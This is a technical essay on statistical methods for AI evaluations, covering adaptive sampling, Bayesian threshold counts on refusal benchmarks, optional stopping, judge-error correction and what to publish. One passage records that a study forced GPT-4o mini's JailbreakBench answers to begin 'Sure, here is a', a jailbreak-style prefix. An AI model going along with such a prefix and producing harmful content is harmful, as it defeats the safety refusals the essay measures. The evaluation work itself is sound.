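On JailbreakBench, GPT-4o mini refuses about 95 of the 100 requests almost every time. At a threshold of 0.95, each of those requests needs a long unbroken run of refusals, so sampling can stop early on few of them. Stopping early on the other five saves at most about 5% of the samples.

Greedy allocation runs most requests four times in a row before moving to a new one. Under the Jeffreys prior, the reward is 0.0193 for a request with no generations, rises to 0.0232 after one refusal, and falls to 0.0190 after four, which is below the reward for a new request. This matches the reported coverage of 26% of the requests after an average of one generation per request, 51% after two and 100% after four. After that, greedy allocation keeps cycling through nearly the whole list, much as equal sampling does.

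Reliable requests take fewer samples to settle when the threshold is lower. After ten straight refusals, the pass probability under the Jeffreys prior is 0.97 at a threshold of 0.8 but only 0.69 at 0.95. Greedy allocation saved 54% to 84% at thresholds of 0.8 or less because it soon settled the reliable requests and used the rest of the budget on the few uncertain ones.

Simulations with known rates fit this explanation. When all 100 inputs had rates near 1, or all had rates near 0, the three methods performed about equally. When half had rates near 1 and half had a rate of 0.75, greedy allocation found the right count fastest. When 95 had rates near 1 and five had a rate of 0.93, the methods differed little at first. But the probability assigned to the right count levelled off under equal sampling and kept rising under the other two methods.

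This result is awkward for safety evaluations because a developer who has trained a system well and sets a high threshold will have many inputs that look alike and little to gain from adaptive sampling.

### What counts as the right answer

The headline savings depend on which reference the error is measured against. Kher and colleagues measured it against the posterior from all the stored generations, which is the answer that sampling everything would have given, including any bias from the prior. They also measured it against the number of inputs whose observed fraction in the stored data is above the threshold. The table divides equal sampling's error by greedy allocation's error at ten generations per input, so a ratio above 1 favours greedy allocation.

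| Benchmark | Error ratio against the full posterior | Error ratio against observed fractions |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 3.40 | 1.11 |
| ALFWorld | 3.01 | 1.02 |
| MT-Bench | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| JailbreakBench | 1.03 | 1.03 |

On the agent tasks, the advantage nearly disappears with the second reference. Kher and colleagues reply that observed fractions from 20 generations are noisy and differ from the full posterior however the evaluator allocates the samples. Both points are fair, but the first reference favours greedy allocation on these tasks. Greedy allocation uses all 20 stored generations first for the borderline inputs that contribute most of the error, when equal sampling has used only ten per input. Once all 20 are used for an input, greedy allocation's pass probability for that input equals the first reference exactly.

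The MT-Bench results are better evidence, because MT-Bench has 100 stored generations per question and the two references give almost the same ratio. So the method probably saves generations when the rates are well spread out, but the agent results don't establish how many it would save when measured against the true rates.

### Comparing two systems

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two systems clears the threshold on more inputs. Running greedy allocation separately on each system will give some inputs many generations under one system and few under the other. The prior has more influence on estimates based on fewer generations, so part of the measured difference between the systems can come from the allocation.

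Kher and colleagues avoid this by adding the two systems' rewards for each input and running both systems on the input with the highest total. Adding the rewards is correct because the two systems' outputs are independent, so the variance of the difference between their threshold counts is the sum of the variances of the two counts.

The test of the rule used 50 simulated inputs and a threshold of 0.9. Both systems had a rate of 0.05 on 34 inputs and 0.995 on six. On the other ten, system A had a rate of 0.60 and system B had a rate of 0.99, so B was better by ten inputs. The table shows how often each method chose B.

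| Method | 25 generations per system | 50 generations per system |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 73.5% | 93.9% |
| Joint greedy allocation | 84.1% | 99.4% |
| Separate greedy allocation | 91.8% | 99.8% |

Joint allocation was more accurate than equal sampling, but separate allocation was the most accurate, so matching the generations reduces accuracy when the budget is very small. The loss is minor by 50 generations per system, and a matched comparison is easier to defend to someone whose system came second. The simulated gap between systems is also wide, whereas two versions of the same model might differ by only one or two inputs, and choosing correctly would then take far more generations.

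### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

The UK AI Security Institute's *optstop*, which Pilditch described in August 2026, is a software package for deciding when to end an evaluation. Its main rule is to stop when a credible interval is narrower than a chosen width. The main tests used a 97% interval and a width of 0.05, or about 2.5 percentage points either way. The rule applies to each input separately and to the average over a group, such as one model on one benchmark. When the group's interval is narrow enough, the software skips the rest of that group.

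Some intervals would take too long to get that narrow, so the software also stops sampling when the width is barely shrinking. It fits a straight line to the most recent widths and checks whether the slope is close to zero.

Pilditch tested the rules in nine settings, covering three types of score, each at low, middle and high performance. Each setting had about 200 inputs with ten runs per input. The software completed all the runs but recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the scores at that point with the scores from the full set of runs. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs across all settings, and 59% to 84% for yes-or-no labels. It would have changed the scores by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1.

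These savings apply to estimating the average score, and data collected with early stopping would be a poor basis for a threshold count. In one setting, GPT-3.5 Turbo on difficult mathematics problems, the software would have stopped after 318 runs over 200 problems. Fewer than two runs per problem can be enough to estimate an average, but they show very little about which problems the model solves reliably. An input would need nearly 60 identical labels in a row before its 97% interval was narrower than 0.05, so with ten runs per input, most of the savings probably came from stopping whole groups of inputs rather than individual ones.

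Evaluators also can't safely combine optstop's group rule with greedy allocation. The software assumes the inputs come in random order, and Pilditch warns that choosing them adaptively may make its stopping decisions invalid. With greedy allocation, an evaluator could instead stop when the standard deviation of the threshold count falls below a level chosen in advance, such as one input.

### Extra caution for rare events

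A rule based on interval width can stop before a rare event has had a chance to occur. To reduce this risk when the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target and requires the slope to be five times flatter.

In a test on simulated data with a true success rate of about 0.65%, the software stopped after 120 runs and estimated 2.7% without the extra caution, compared with 910 runs and an estimate of 0.8% with it. However, the test applied the caution to any estimate below 10%, while the default threshold is 1%. The default might not have prevented the early stop, because the estimate at that point was 2.7%.

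The caution applies only near a rate of 0, because Pilditch designed it for finding rare successes on difficult tasks. A safety evaluator is usually concerned with rare failures, such as a system that refuses 99.5% of the time but occasionally complies. If the judge labels refusals as 1, the rate is near 1 and the software applies no extra caution. The evaluator should instead label non-refusals as 1, so that the rate is 0.5% and the caution applies. With a symmetric prior, swapping the labels doesn't change what the posterior implies about the system.

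The software's estimate for a single input also uses an unusual prior, which depends on the results. If $\hat p$ is the observed fraction after n runs, the default parameters are

$$\alpha = \max(\gamma\hat p,\ 0.5), \qquad \beta = \max(\gamma(1-\hat p),\ 0.5), \qquad \gamma = 2e^{-n/10}$$

After five successes in five runs, this gives a prior of about Beta(1.21, 0.5). It already leans towards success because it is based on the same five runs that the update will count again. Pilditch acknowledges that this isn't a prior in the strict sense, so the usual Bayesian argument for stopping at any time doesn't strictly apply. The practical effect is small because from 14 runs onwards both parameters are 0.5, which is the ordinary Jeffreys prior, though the extra caution makes this take longer. The group estimate avoids the problem by using a fixed prior.

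### Does it matter that the data decided when to stop?

Looking at the results before deciding whether to continue, called optional stopping, leaves the posterior formula unchanged. Suppose the evaluator sees r refusals and n − r non-refusals and then stops. The probability of this history is $\theta^r(1-\theta)^{n-r}$ times the probability of the evaluator's choices given the labels. The evaluator doesn't know θ, so those choices depend on it only through the labels, and their probability cancels in Bayes' rule. The same argument covers greedy allocation, because the choice of the next input depends only on earlier labels.

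Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, used simulations to argue that optional stopping is not a problem for Bayesians. One simulation drew data from either of two hypotheses and continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 for one of them, or until there were 25 observations. Among the simulated experiments that ended with the same odds, the two hypotheses had produced the data in about that ratio. This held with or without early stopping. Rouder objects that critics ask how often the method errs when a particular hypothesis is true, whereas a Bayesian asks what to believe given the data.

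De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeated and extended these simulations. They agree with the result but note that it depends on drawing the unknown quantity from the same prior that the analysis uses. When they used fixed values instead, the stated odds could be wrong under early stopping. They conclude that only someone whose prior adequately represents their actual beliefs can fully rely on Rouder's argument. Most people instead use default priors chosen for convenience.

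This objection applies to the priors in this method. In the earlier benchmark, all 1,000 inputs have a refusal rate of 0.94, just below the threshold. An evaluator who uses the uniform prior and checks each input once, after 58 generations, will wrongly pass about 28 of them. An evaluator who checks after every generation, passes an input as soon as its pass probability reaches 0.95 and gives up after 207 generations will wrongly pass about 59. Repeated checking roughly doubles the number of mistakes, even though the posterior formula is the same in both cases.

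The problem gets worse with more checks. *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests* reports that, for an ordinary significance test with a 5% error rate, the chance of wrongly rejecting a true hypothesis rises to 14% with five tests and 25% with 20, and approaches 100% if the testing never ends. Similarly, if an input's rate is exactly 0.95, an evaluator who keeps sampling indefinitely will eventually see a pass probability above 0.95.

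Using an input's earlier results to decide whether to run it again can also bias its observed fraction. Suppose an input has a refusal rate of 0.5, and the evaluator runs it a second time only if the first run is a refusal. The observed fraction is then 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, which averages 0.375.

The prior must also not depend on the stopping rule. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) notes that Rouder's result relies on this and that several standard default priors violate it. For example, the general rule behind the Jeffreys prior gives Beta(0.5, 0.5) when the evaluator fixes the number of generations in advance, but Beta(0.5, 0) when the evaluator samples until reaching a fixed number of non-refusals. An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing Beta(0.5, 0.5) at the start and keeping it.

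Rouder's argument is sound when the prior roughly matches the spread of rates across the benchmark, so it is more convincing for a well-fitted shared prior than for separate uniform priors. An evaluator who has only default priors and will publish a pass or fail for each input should side with the critics. Rouder also thinks researchers should perhaps state the stopping rule before collecting data, which is good advice under either view.

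### Guarantees that allow repeated checks

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each generation, with a stated probability that all of them contain the true rate. The guarantee therefore holds no matter when or why the evaluator stops.

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one for the rate of unwanted outputs on a single prompt. With n generations and an allowed error probability of δ, the interval is the observed rate plus or minus

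$$r_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\log_2(2n)/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The evaluator stops when the whole interval is on one side of the limit. This rule is valid but requires many runs. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails to refuse at most 5% of the time takes about 1,220 refusals in a row, compared with 59 for a test with a fixed number of runs. The formula assumes that labels always vary as much as they would at a rate of 0.5, which wastes a lot of data when nearly every label is the same.

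The beta posterior gives a sequence that needs far fewer generations. At each step, the evaluator keeps every rate at which the posterior's height is more than 0.05 times the prior's height. For the true rate, the prior's height divided by the posterior's height starts at 1 and, on average, neither rises nor falls. By Ville's inequality, a standard result, such a ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, the point at which the true rate would be dropped, however long the evaluator continues. Under the uniform prior, all rates up to 0.95 drop out after 158 straight refusals. This is about 100 more refusals than the fixed test needs, but the evaluator can check after every generation. The guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong, and it still holds for each input if the evaluator uses greedy allocation.

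Other confidence sequences cover whole benchmarks. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a new model's average accuracy and uses older models' answers to help choose the questions. As Kher and colleagues point out, it doesn't account for random variation between repeated runs of the same question. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) covers leaderboards. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, it determined whether each model belonged in the top three using 6.2% of the full evaluation. It doesn't cover choosing questions adaptively, and methods with a fixed sample size can establish more at an early check if the evaluator planned that check in advance.

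An evaluator can also separate searching from testing. Greedy allocation is a good way to find borderline inputs with few generations. For the few inputs where a wrong pass would be serious, the evaluator can then discard the earlier labels and run a new test of fixed length, such as 59 generations with no failures allowed.

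## When the counts do not mean what the model assumes

A run of 59 refusals is very little evidence if the provider stored the first refusal and returned it another 58 times. The posterior formula uses only the count and the total for each input, so it gives the same answer whether the generations were independent or copies, and whether the judge was right or wrong. The evaluator has to check for copied generations and judge errors by other means.

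### Generations that depend on each other

Caching is the extreme case. If 50 refusals are all copies of one stored answer, the evaluator has seen only one refusal. Under the uniform prior, the probability that the rate exceeds 0.95 is then 0.10, not 0.93. Reusing random seeds has a similar effect, because 50 runs that share five seeds contain little more than five independent outputs. Long answers sampled at a temperature of 1 almost never match word for word, so an evaluator who keeps the full text can usually spot copies. Short stock refusals are harder to check because they often match even when sampled independently.

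Weaker dependence is harder to see. Suppose an input's refusal rate averages 0.94 but varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two generations from the same day then have a correlation, ρ, of 0.05²/(0.94 × 0.06), or 0.044. If the evaluator takes n generations in daily batches of b, they carry as much information about the long-run rate as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(b-1)\rho}$$

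independent ones. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use the same correction for repeated runs of one problem.

In this example, 50 generations on a single day carry about as much information as 16 independent ones, and ten a day for five days carry as much as about 36. Even 1,000 generations on one day are equivalent to only about 22, because they all share that day's rate. As a rough correction, the evaluator can multiply the counts of refusals and non-refusals by n_eff/n before adding them to the prior. For 47 refusals in 50 generations on one day, this lowers the bottom of the 95% credible interval from 0.84 to about 0.71.

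Agents that use the live web have an extra source of dependence. One of the 27 GAIA questions in the study by Kher and colleagues is about the birds in a particular YouTube video. If the video went offline halfway through the evaluation, the success rate on that question would probably fall for all later runs.

A provider may also update the system during the evaluation. The posterior then describes an average of the old and new systems, but future users will get only the new one. An evaluator who finishes all 50 generations for one input before starting the next may mistake the update's effect for a difference between inputs. Unlike greedy allocation, cycling through the inputs spreads the change evenly across them.

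### Comparing batches over time

A simple check is to split the generations for each input into an earlier and a later half and compare the non-refusals. A single input rarely has enough of them to show a change, so the evaluator should add up the results for all the inputs. Let $d_m$ be the number of non-refusals for input m in n generations, and A the total number in the earlier half. If nothing changed, A should be close to half of all the non-refusals, and

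$$z = \frac{A-\tfrac12\sum_m d_m}{\sqrt{\sum_m \dfrac{d_m(n-d_m)}{4(n-1)}}}$$

should rarely be above 2 or below −2.

Suppose 100 inputs each have 3 non-refusals in 50 generations, and 125 of the 300 non-refusals fall in the earlier half and 175 in the later half. Then z is −2.9, and a value at least this far from zero would occur by chance in about one in 300 evaluations. The check can miss an update that makes the system stricter on some topics and looser on others, so it is worth repeating for each category.

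Zhou and colleagues ran a similar check on 13,860 programs written by 14 models. Pass rates differed by at most 1.4 percentage points between the five runs, no more than would be expected by chance. But they had sent the requests in bulk jobs, and the providers processed them in an unknown order, so the check couldn't detect a change over time. They advise recording the time of each request or interleaving the runs.

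### How much hosted models change

The evidence for regular daily cycles is weak. For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent the same physics question to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months and scored the answers from 0 to 1. They found no long-term drift, but attributed about 20% of the variance in the ten-run averages to daily and weekly cycles.

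The study's figures cast doubt on the claimed cycles. It tested about 87 frequencies with a 5% false-positive rate for each, so about four should have passed by chance, and six passed. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so sampling alone should give averages of ten scores a standard deviation of about 0.082. The reported results imply about 0.083, whereas real cycles of the claimed size would raise it to about 0.091. The study's advice to spread the runs evenly over a full week is still sensible, and following it usually costs nothing extra.

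Day-to-day comparisons have the same difficulty. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about 100 everyday tests once a day on current models. Over two weeks in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 repeatedly swapped places. With one run a day, sampling noise could explain this. If 20 of 100 tests had a 50% success rate and the rest never varied, the daily score would have a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points even if the model did not change. In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly between July 26 and 27, and OpenAI announced changes to the model on July 29. The dip and the changes may be connected, but so small a dip is weak evidence of that. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), GPT-4.1's average performance stayed fairly stable over five days, although it responded faster at the weekend.

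Sudden changes are better documented. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 hosted endpoints every hour for more than four months. Each time, they requested one token and checked whether the probabilities returned with it had changed. At six of the ten providers, they detected between 0.8 and 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. At those rates, an endpoint has roughly a 2% to 4% chance of changing during a week-long evaluation, and a 55% to 89% chance of changing in the year after it. Many of these changes may be too small to affect refusals, because the test can detect a single step of further training.

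Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. If each request independently had the same 16% chance of reaching a faulty server, the binomial model would still hold, and θ would be the rate of the behaviour across the mix of faulty and working servers that users got. If all of an evaluator's requests went to the same server, the estimated rate could be far from that overall rate.

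The same paper describes an inexpensive test for model changes that needs only the output text. The evaluator looks for short prompts where, at the lowest temperature, two tokens are almost exactly tied to be the first token of the answer. Even a small change to the model can break such a tie, so the evaluator samples these prompts before and after the main runs and compares the answers. The test won't work as designed on systems that ignore the temperature setting, such as Claude Sonnet 5.

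### What judge errors do to the posterior

Suppose a judge recognises a share s of true refusals and wrongly labels a share f of non-refusals as refusals. An output can get the label 1 in either of two ways, so the rate of 1s is

$$\theta_{\text{obs}} = \theta s + (1-\theta)f$$

If the true refusal rate is 0.97, s is 0.97 and f is 0.10, the observed rate is 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.944. The system meets a threshold of 0.95 but appears to fail it.

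More generations make this worse, because the posterior narrows around 0.944 and the evaluator becomes almost certain of the wrong answer. With a uniform prior and labels that match the observed rate, the pass probability is about 0.24 after 100 generations, 0.17 after 1,000 and 0.003 after 10,000.

Judge errors can also make a system look better than it is. With the same judge, a system that never refuses would appear to refuse 10% of the time. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the observed rate is too high when θ is below f/(1 − s + f) and too low when θ is above it. For this judge the threshold is about 0.77, so the observed refusal rate is too low for any system that refuses more often than that.

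Kher and colleagues point out that if the judge's labels are partly random, the formulas still hold, but θ then describes the whole evaluation pipeline, not just the system. That is enough to predict future labels, but not to support a developer's claim that the system itself refuses 95% of the time. A judge that always makes the same mistakes also biases the estimate of the system's behaviour.

Their JailbreakBench labels could have errors, mainly compliant outputs counted as refusals. They checked by hand only the outputs without a standard refusal phrase, so they could have missed an output that apologised and then complied.

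Automatic checks aren't always exact. Zhou and colleagues used LeetCode, a programming site that runs each program against hidden tests, but its time-limit verdicts can differ between two submissions of identical code. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, note that ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers also add errors. If the reference answer is wrong, a good system can have a measured success rate near zero on that question, however many times the evaluator runs it.

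### Correcting for judge error

If s and f are known, the evaluator can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{obs}}-f}{s-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. In the example, it gives (0.944 − 0.10)/0.87 = 0.97. But 49 refusals in 50 would give 1.01, which is impossible because a rate can't exceed 1.

A Bayesian correction avoids impossible values. A true rate of 0.95 corresponds to an observed rate of 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.9265, so the evaluator can move the threshold to $\nu' = \nu s+(1-\nu)f$. The observed rate must also lie between f and s. With a uniform prior on the true rate and F as the cumulative distribution function of Beta(r + 1, n − r + 1), the corrected pass probability is

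$$P(\theta>\nu \mid r) = \frac{F(s)-F(\nu')}{F(s)-F(f)}$$

Allowing for judging errors changes the posterior probability that the true refusal rate exceeds 0.95. For 47 refusals in 50, the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.49, because some of the three apparent non-refusals may be judging errors. For 50 in 50, it falls from 0.93 to 0.90, because unreliable labels make a perfect record slightly weaker evidence.

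In practice, the evaluator has to estimate s and f from outputs that people have also labelled. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their interval. With an unlimited number of judge labels, the remaining variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{\theta^2 s(1-s)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}\right]$$

where m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-labelled refusals and non-refusals. In one of their examples, the judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and labels 30% of outputs correct. It takes about 200 human-labelled outputs to get a 95% interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

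Checking a safety threshold requires more precision than that. In the refusal example, 100 human-labelled refusals and 100 non-refusals leave an uncertainty of about ±3.7 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 0.97 from 0.95. Reducing it to ±1 point would take about 1,400 labelled refusals.

Lee and colleagues suggest starting with ten human-labelled outputs of each type, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two types. Here their rule gives about nine refusals for every non-refusal, and with 200 labels this split reduces the uncertainty to about 2.8 points. Using the judge's own labels to find the extra examples would bias the estimates of s and f.

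Labelling outputs by hand can work better than using a judge. If people label 200 randomly chosen outputs, the uncertainty in a refusal rate of 0.97 is about 2.4 points. Using the same effort to correct judge labels leaves more uncertainty, even with an unlimited number of them. Lee and colleagues tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models, and none could beat direct human labelling. GPT-4.1-mini could on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Judges are most useful when they are very accurate or when the true rate is near 0.5.

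The human-labelled set can have a different proportion of refusals from the benchmark, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. Those rates can differ when evaluators compare systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one calibration set for several models if the judge is more accurate on some than on others. Suppose two systems both refuse 97% of the time, but the judge recognises 97% of the first system's refusals and 93% of the second's. If the evaluator corrects both results using the first system's recognition rate, the second system's corrected refusal rate is 92.5%, which makes it appear 4.5 points worse than the first.

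A judge's accuracy can also vary between inputs. A judge that recognises 97% of refusals overall might miss 3% of them on every input, or miss all of them on three inputs out of 100. An average error rate is usually enough to correct the benchmark mean in either case, but it can't correct the threshold count in the second, so the evaluator should read some outputs from every input that appears to fail.

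### One wording and one set of settings

The posterior also applies only to the input as the evaluator sent it. Kher and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to begin each JailbreakBench answer with "Sure, here is a", followed by the harmful content. Their refusal rates therefore apply to requests with that instruction and could be different for the plain requests.

More runs with one wording, system prompt or temperature don't show how the system behaves with another. Zhou and colleagues gave each model the same 99 programming problems with a detailed prompt and with a shorter one. Gemini 2.5 Flash's pass rate was 54.1% with the detailed prompt and 48.3% with the shorter one, while GPT-4.1's was 59.6% and 59.8%. The study had too few problems to reliably detect differences smaller than about five percentage points. An evaluator who cares about several wordings should treat each as a separate input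 and average the results.

### The benchmark or a wider population

We could estimate the rate perfectly for every input in a benchmark and still not know how the system handles other prompts. Ye separates claims about the fixed list of inputs from claims about the population it represents. Claims about the fixed list suit comparisons of two models on a published benchmark, because anyone who repeats the evaluation will use the same questions. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) instead treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, so the choice of questions adds uncertainty.

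Zhou and colleagues measured the difference with 99 LeetCode problems and five runs per problem. Let $\mu_w$ be the average of θ(1 − θ) over the problems, $\sigma_b^2$ the variance of the rates between problems, M the number of problems and n the number of runs per problem. The variance of the average score is

$$\text{fixed list: } \frac{\mu_w}{Mn} \qquad\qquad \text{wider population: } \frac{1}{M}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\mu_w}{n}\right)$$

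A common shortcut is to treat all 495 runs as independent draws with a single success rate. This gives the wrong interval for both purposes, as it does for GPT-4.1's score of 59.6%.

| Calculation | Width of the 95% interval for GPT-4.1, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fixed list of 99 problems | 4.1 |
| All 495 runs pooled | 8.6 |
| Wider population of problems | 18.2 |

Across 14 models, the pooled interval was typically 1.96 times too wide for the fixed list of problems, because pooling treats lasting differences in difficulty as noise. It was also 2.05 times too narrow for the wider population of problems, because five runs of one problem provide much less information than five different problems.

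The beta-binomial posterior for the benchmark mean gives an interval for the fixed list of problems, and more generations do little to narrow an interval for the wider population of problems. For the typical model in the study, unlimited runs would have made the population interval 14% narrower than a single run did. This figure is from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, where about 80% of the problems gave the same result in all five runs. Repetition would help more on a benchmark with more mixed results.

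For population claims, whether to add runs or problems depends on their relative cost. Zhou and colleagues estimate that repeated runs became worthwhile on their benchmark when a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a generation.

The same limit applies to a threshold count. Suppose an evaluator tests a system on 100 harmful requests and knows for certain that it refuses 94 of them more than 95% of the time. If those 100 were a random sample of all harmful requests, the share it refuses that reliably would have a 95% credible interval of 0.88 to 0.97 under a uniform prior. Near-duplicate prompts would widen the interval. Benchmark designers also rarely choose prompts at random, and attackers choose theirs to succeed, so even the wider interval may be too optimistic about real use.

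### What to publish

Others can recompute and challenge the results only if the evaluator publishes what went into them. The table shows what a report on a refusal benchmark should contain.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Full text of each request, including the template and system prompt |
| Counts | Input 12: 47 refusals in 50, with the label and time of each generation |
| Prior | Beta(1, 1) for each input, chosen before the first run |
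| Threshold and confidence | 0.95, with a pass probability of at least 0.95 |
| Sampling rule | 50 generations per input, cycling through the list |
| System | Provider, exact model version, tools and known filters |
| Settings | Temperature, top-p and output limit in the requests as sent |
| Dates | First and last request, and any announced updates in between |
| Judge | Version and instructions; recognised 194 of 200 refusals and mislabelled 5 of 50 non-refusals |

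Researchers should take the sampling settings from the requests sent to the model. Zhou and colleagues found a top-p of 0.9 in their logs for Claude models, although their software had never sent that setting to Anthropic. They had to reconstruct the real settings from the code in use on each date.

Totals for the whole benchmark aren't enough. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) ran its evaluation twice but did not keep the judge's verdicts on each question from the first run. It therefore couldn't compare the runs question by question, and had to calculate the uncertainty as if the two sets of results were unrelated.

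A report should also give the judge's accuracy as counts instead of percentages. A judge that recognises 32 of 33 refusals and one that recognises 194 of 200 are both about 97% accurate on those refusals, but under a uniform prior the 95% credible interval is 0.85 to 0.99 for the first and 0.94 to 0.99 for the second.
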